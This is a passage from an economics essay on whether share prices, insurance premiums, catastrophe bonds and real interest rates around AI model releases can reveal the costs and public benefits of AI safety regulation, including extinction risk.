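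This evidence covers young private companies, which have no share price. However, the comparison can exaggerate the loss if investors move their money instead of withdrawing it. Suppose Europe has 100 deals a year and the US has 200, and after a new rule ten deals move from Europe to the US. European deals fall by 10% and American deals rise by 5%, so the rule appears to have reduced European deals by 15%, or 15 deals. Europe has lost only ten, and the total is still 300.

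*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examines customers' choices by tracking which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google's and Facebook's, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

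That is the pattern Sacks warns about, and it came from a rule meant to restrain companies like Google. But by the end of 2018 the changes had disappeared overall, lasting only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A study that stopped after a month would not have shown that most of the shift towards incumbents was temporary. The GDPR also applies to small companies, with limited exceptions, while SB 53 and similar AI laws exempt most of them. Its effect on startups is therefore probably a rough upper limit for the effect of a law with a well-chosen threshold.

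For AI, the number of deals is a better measure than the amount of money. OpenAI's $110 billion round equaled 22,000 startup investments of $5 million each, so total funding could reach a record while thousands of small developers closed. Counts can also mislead. Rishabh and Shreeti found that economies with more venture funding had more AI companies, but funding may follow promising companies as well as create them. They also left out companies worth less than $500 million because the data were poor, and a fixed compliance cost would hurt those companies most.

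A closer equivalent of the website study would track which AI models customers use. OpenRouter's weekly records, which Borri and colleagues used to build their AI factor, include models from private labs. A researcher could use them to check whether small developers lost users after a rule took effect and whether they had recovered six months later. Comparing models that the rule covers with similar ones that it exempts would help separate the rule's effect from that of a new release. The records wouldn't include developers that gave up before releasing a model.

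## Can any market price show what the public gains?

A lab's share price measures what its owners stand to gain or lose, and they can lose from a rule that is very good for everyone else. Suppose a safety rule costs a lab $10 billion and removes a 1% chance that one of its models does $5 trillion of damage to other people. The rule averts $50 billion of expected harm, five times its cost. If the lab would never have had to pay for that damage, its value falls by the full $10 billion, or 1.1% for the $900 billion lab in the earlier examples.

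Making the lab liable helps less than one might expect. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what their shares are worth, but victims can't normally go after their houses and savings. The rule therefore saves shareholders only

$$p \times q \times \min(H, V)$$

where $p$ is the chance of disaster that the rule removes, $q$ is the chance that a court makes the lab pay, $H$ is the harm and $V$ is the lab's value. Even if the victims were certain to win, the saving would be 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion, and the shares would still fall by $1 billion. If the victims had a 20% chance of winning, the shares would fall by $8.2 billion. A disaster might also wipe out the lab without any lawsuit, because customers left or the government closed it, but that can't raise the saving above $9 billion. Once the damage passes $900 billion, the lab's shareholders have no financial reason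 to care how much worse it gets.

Share prices also leave out most of what users gain. Suppose 100 million subscribers each pay $200 a year for a service worth $500 to them, and the lab makes a $50 profit on each. A rule that took the service off the market for a year would cost the lab $5 billion and its users $30 billion. Critics of regulation could fairly object that an event study misses most of the damage.

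### Other companies' shares

A pension fund that owns part of every listed company has a wider interest than the lab's founders. If $2 trillion of the $5 trillion of damage would fall on other listed companies, such as banks and power suppliers, then removing the 1% risk is worth $20 billion to their owners. After subtracting the lab's $10 billion loss, the fund's companies gain $10 billion overall.

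But nobody could detect that gain. If all listed companies together are worth $70 trillion, it would raise their value by 0.014%. With daily noise of 1%, the whole market would have to move by about 2%, or $1.4 trillion, for the result to be statistically significant. A standard event study also starts by subtracting the index return, which removes any benefit that all companies share. Even major model releases don't visibly move the index. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that the S&P 500 behaved much the same around 30 of them as around randomly chosen dates.

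The index also omits people who own no shares, and most harm to health. It can rise because companies are charging their customers more.

Business customers' shares might show some of what users gain, as steel buyers' shares did in the merger research. Borri and colleagues found that retail shares moved most positively with growth in AI use, and shares in health and non-durable goods most negatively. These movements don't show whether AI helps shoppers or patients, because a company's shareholders and its customers can fare differently. If AI lets a hospital diagnose a disease with one cheap scan instead of three expensive ones, patients gain and the company that sells the scans loses. And if competition makes retailers pass their savings on to shoppers, the shoppers' gain doesn't appear in any share price.

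### Insurance premiums and catastrophe bonds

Insurers have to estimate harm to other people, because they pay the claims. Suppose an insurer agrees to cover up to $1 billion of damage caused by a lab's models, and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a loss that large. It charges $10 million a year for the risk and $5 million for its expenses and profit. If a new rule halves that chance, the premium should fall by about $5 million.

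The premium shows roughly how likely the insurer thinks a big loss is, but it can't show that the worst case is $5 trillion, because the policy stops paying at $1 billion. A researcher could estimate the benefit by multiplying the half-percentage-point fall in that probability by a separate estimate of the damage. Using the $5 trillion figure would give a benefit of $25 billion, which is too high if most accidents that reach $1 billion stop well short of $5 trillion.

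Insurers usually set premiums once a year and in private, so premiums can't show a reaction within a two-day event window. Insurers' shares trade every day, but a safety rule could raise or lower their price. A safety rule makes existing policies more profitable by reducing claims, but competition then lowers premiums at renewal, and safer customers may buy less cover.

Catastrophe bonds come closer to what an event study needs. Investors put up money that an insurer keeps if a specified disaster happens. Otherwise, they get it back with extra interest. Investors can trade the bonds, so the price can respond to news. For example, a bond covering severe cyberattacks might pay 8 percentage points above the safe interest rate, with 3 points to offset a 3% annual chance of losing everything and 5 points as a reward for bearing that risk. If a rule lowered the chance to 2%, the extra interest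 investors demand should fall to about 7 points.

However, the return that investors demand for bearing risk also changes. After a bad hurricane season, investors in catastrophe bonds may have less money to put at risk and so demand more for covering cyberattacks too. Cyber bonds also cover attacks that don't involve AI. And the cover runs out in the disasters that matter most, because a bond pays no more than investors put up. Ordinary insurance has a similar limit, since an AI failure that hit thousands of insured companies at once could bankrupt the insurer, whose shareholders have limited liability.

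### Why interest rates might reflect both growth and extinction

Long-term interest rates depend on everyone who saves or borrows, so they could in principle reflect a much larger part of the public's stake. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest after inflation) would already be high. By transformative AI they meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their argument applies whether investors expect AI to make people rich or to kill them. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Since 30- to 50-year real rates were low, either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

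Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is

$$r = \rho + \delta + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the annual chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\sigma$ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. If $\rho$ is 1%, $\sigma$ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. Adding an extinction risk of 1% a year raises the real rate by one point, the same as an extra point of growth.

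Reasonably good evidence supports the growth half of the argument. Using forecasts covering up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

The evidence on extinction is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. A comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found that people saved less where they thought nuclear war was more likely. Both findings fit the theory, though neither involves a threat to everyone.

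The Ramsey rule also explains why the stock market is a poor gauge of expected growth. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. If $\rho$ is 3% and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 2% lowers share prices by 20%. If $\sigma$ is 2, the same news raises them by 25%. Economists' estimates of $\sigma$ fall on both sides of 1, where the two effects cancel. (One sentence of the paper has the direction backwards, but its numerical example is right.)

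### High rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues first wrote. They are easiest to measure from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The 10-year TIPS auction in November 2025 produced a real yield of 1.843% (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). At the equivalent auction on 19 November 2026, the yield was 2.903%, the highest for that maturity since 2002, according to the German analysis *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). Four days later, the 30-year real yield was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026).

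Under the Ramsey rule with $\sigma = 1$, the 1.06-percentage-point rise in the 10-year yield could equally mean that investors expect consumption to grow about one percentage point faster each year or that they see an extra 10% chance of human extinction within ten years.

Bond yields have probably risen for more ordinary reasons. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was running a deficit of about 6% of national income, and investors expected central banks to raise rates. When so many borrowers compete for money, lenders can charge more even if they have no view about the end of the world.

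The borrowing suggests that companies have high hopes for AI, since they wouldn't otherwise borrow so much. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer companies' expectations from their capital spending. The five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts put the 2026 figure at about double. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so they must expect very fast growth. But a company's investment plans, like its share price, reflect the profits it hopes to make and leave out harm to outsiders.

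### Bond yields around model releases

Looking at changes around AI news, as an event study does, avoids some of the problems with the level of rates. Andrews and Farboodi used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. More than half of the dates fall in 2025, so the event windows overlap. They therefore fitted one regression to every day's change in a bond yield:

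$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-15}^{15} a_j \, D_{t,\tau+j} + e_t$$

$D_{t,\tau+j}$ equals 1 if day $t$ is $j$ trading days after release $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the $a_j$ is the total change in the yield from 15 days before a release to 15 days after. Another version uses 30 days on each side.

Yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts a rise if the releases made transformative AI look closer. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the probability of such a result by chance was 3.9% for the shorter window and 13.2% for the longer one. A second method, which shifts the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%.

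They then split the releases using Metaculus, a site where people forecast when general AI will arrive. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17 releases when the median forecast moved earlier. In the shorter window, the probability of seeing falls that large by chance was 0.7%. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases.

In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of risk. Both figures are hard to believe. For the second to be right, investors must have put the annual chance at 2.93% or more before the first release, which is about one in four over a decade.

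Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower rates. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). As Andrews and Farboodi describe the model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion, that rates rise before AI arrives, using a model in which wealthier households end up controlling more of the AI labour.

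Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes the government's debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. That may be part of the answer, but if investors had become less worried about the debt, one would expect the cost of insuring against a US default to have fallen around the releases, and it mostly didn't change.

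The finding also depends on which models a researcher counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around those of open models, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit from the technology, since open and closed models use similar technology, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

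### What a rule would do to interest rates

A safety rule could change both expected growth and expected risk. The examples below use invented rules, with $\sigma$ set to 1 and all figures in percentage points a year.

| Rule | Change in extinction risk | Change in growth | Change in real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork that slows AI and makes nobody safer | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Testing that catches dangerous models at no cost to growth | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
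| Testing that also persuades more businesses to use AI | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| A rule that everyone ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst rule in the table has the same effect on interest rates as an excellent one, and the best has the same effect as a rule that does nothing.

Growth may not have a predictable effect on interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI invents a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a person's life and costs $500,000, people who expect it have good reason to save more, which could lower rates.

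Even a clear prediction would be hard to test, because other news can move yields by much more. If the excellent rule became 5 percentage points more likely, real rates should fall by 0.01 points. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports that 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 points in August 2026, when the US Treasury announced that it would buy back more long-term bonds. *US-Anleihen* reported that the ordinary 10-year yield fell by 0.10 points on the morning of 25 November, as technology shares dropped and investors sought safer assets. A rule that frightened technology investors could lower yields in the same way, whatever its effect on safety.

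### Why nobody can buy protection against extinction

A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out within ten years would be worth nothing to a buyer, whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%, because the buyer could never spend the money. A seller would accept a dollar for it. The price of protection normally rises with the risk, but this contract's price would stay near zero at any level of risk, so it wouldn't change if a rule removed the risk entirely.

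Chow and colleagues note that extinction sets the return on shares and bonds alike to −100%, so investors can't avoid the loss by switching from one to the other. They can only spend more now. At a real rate of 2.9%, a bond that pays $100 in ten years costs about $75. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction before then, and nothing else changes, they will pay only about $68, and the yield rises to 4.0%.

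Andrews and Farboodi compared the prices of TIPS and ordinary Treasury bonds. A higher chance of extinction should lower both by the same proportion, so the ratio between them shouldn't change. The ratio did change around model releases for bonds of nine years or longer, though the evidence was only marginally significant. This suggests that beliefs about extinction (or unlimited plenty) weren't the only cause of the fall in yields, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, if at all.

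The risk of a disaster that most people would survive has the opposite effect on rates. Safe bonds would still pay out after a catastrophe that halved people's incomes, when they would need the money most, so investors who fear one pay more for those bonds, which lowers the yield. A rule that reduced both kinds of risk would push rates in both directions.

### Do investors know something about risk anyway?

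The case for trusting investors is that a price combines the knowledge of thousands of people with money at stake. Chow and colleagues provide some support for this by showing that high real interest rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, though the periods overlap and the sample is small.

Investors also seem to have judged danger sensibly during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Chow and colleagues cite Finer, who found that shares fell further at US companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles, according to intelligence that was secret at the time. They also cite Burdekin and Siklos, who concluded from share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war.

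The first result is good evidence that prices can reflect who is most at risk from a disaster that others would survive. The second is harder to interpret. Share prices might have held up because investors thought war unlikely, or because they saw no point in selling shares for cash that would be worthless after a nuclear war.

Investors who think market prices understate the risk of cyberattacks can buy shares in security companies and profit if they are right. If they think prices understate the risk of extinction, they can bet on higher interest rates, but they profit only if other investors come to agree with them before it happens. This gives them much less reason to research the risk or trade on what they find. News coverage doesn't supply the missing information, since Shen could not build a usable measure from articles about AI safety failures.

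Researchers can at least check prices for smaller harms against what happens later. If insurers charge 200 AI developers premiums that imply each has a 1% chance of a large claim per year, about 20 such claims should follow in a decade. Fifty claims would show that the insurers had underestimated the risk. Nobody can make the same check for extinction, because every price history comes from a market whose investors survived.
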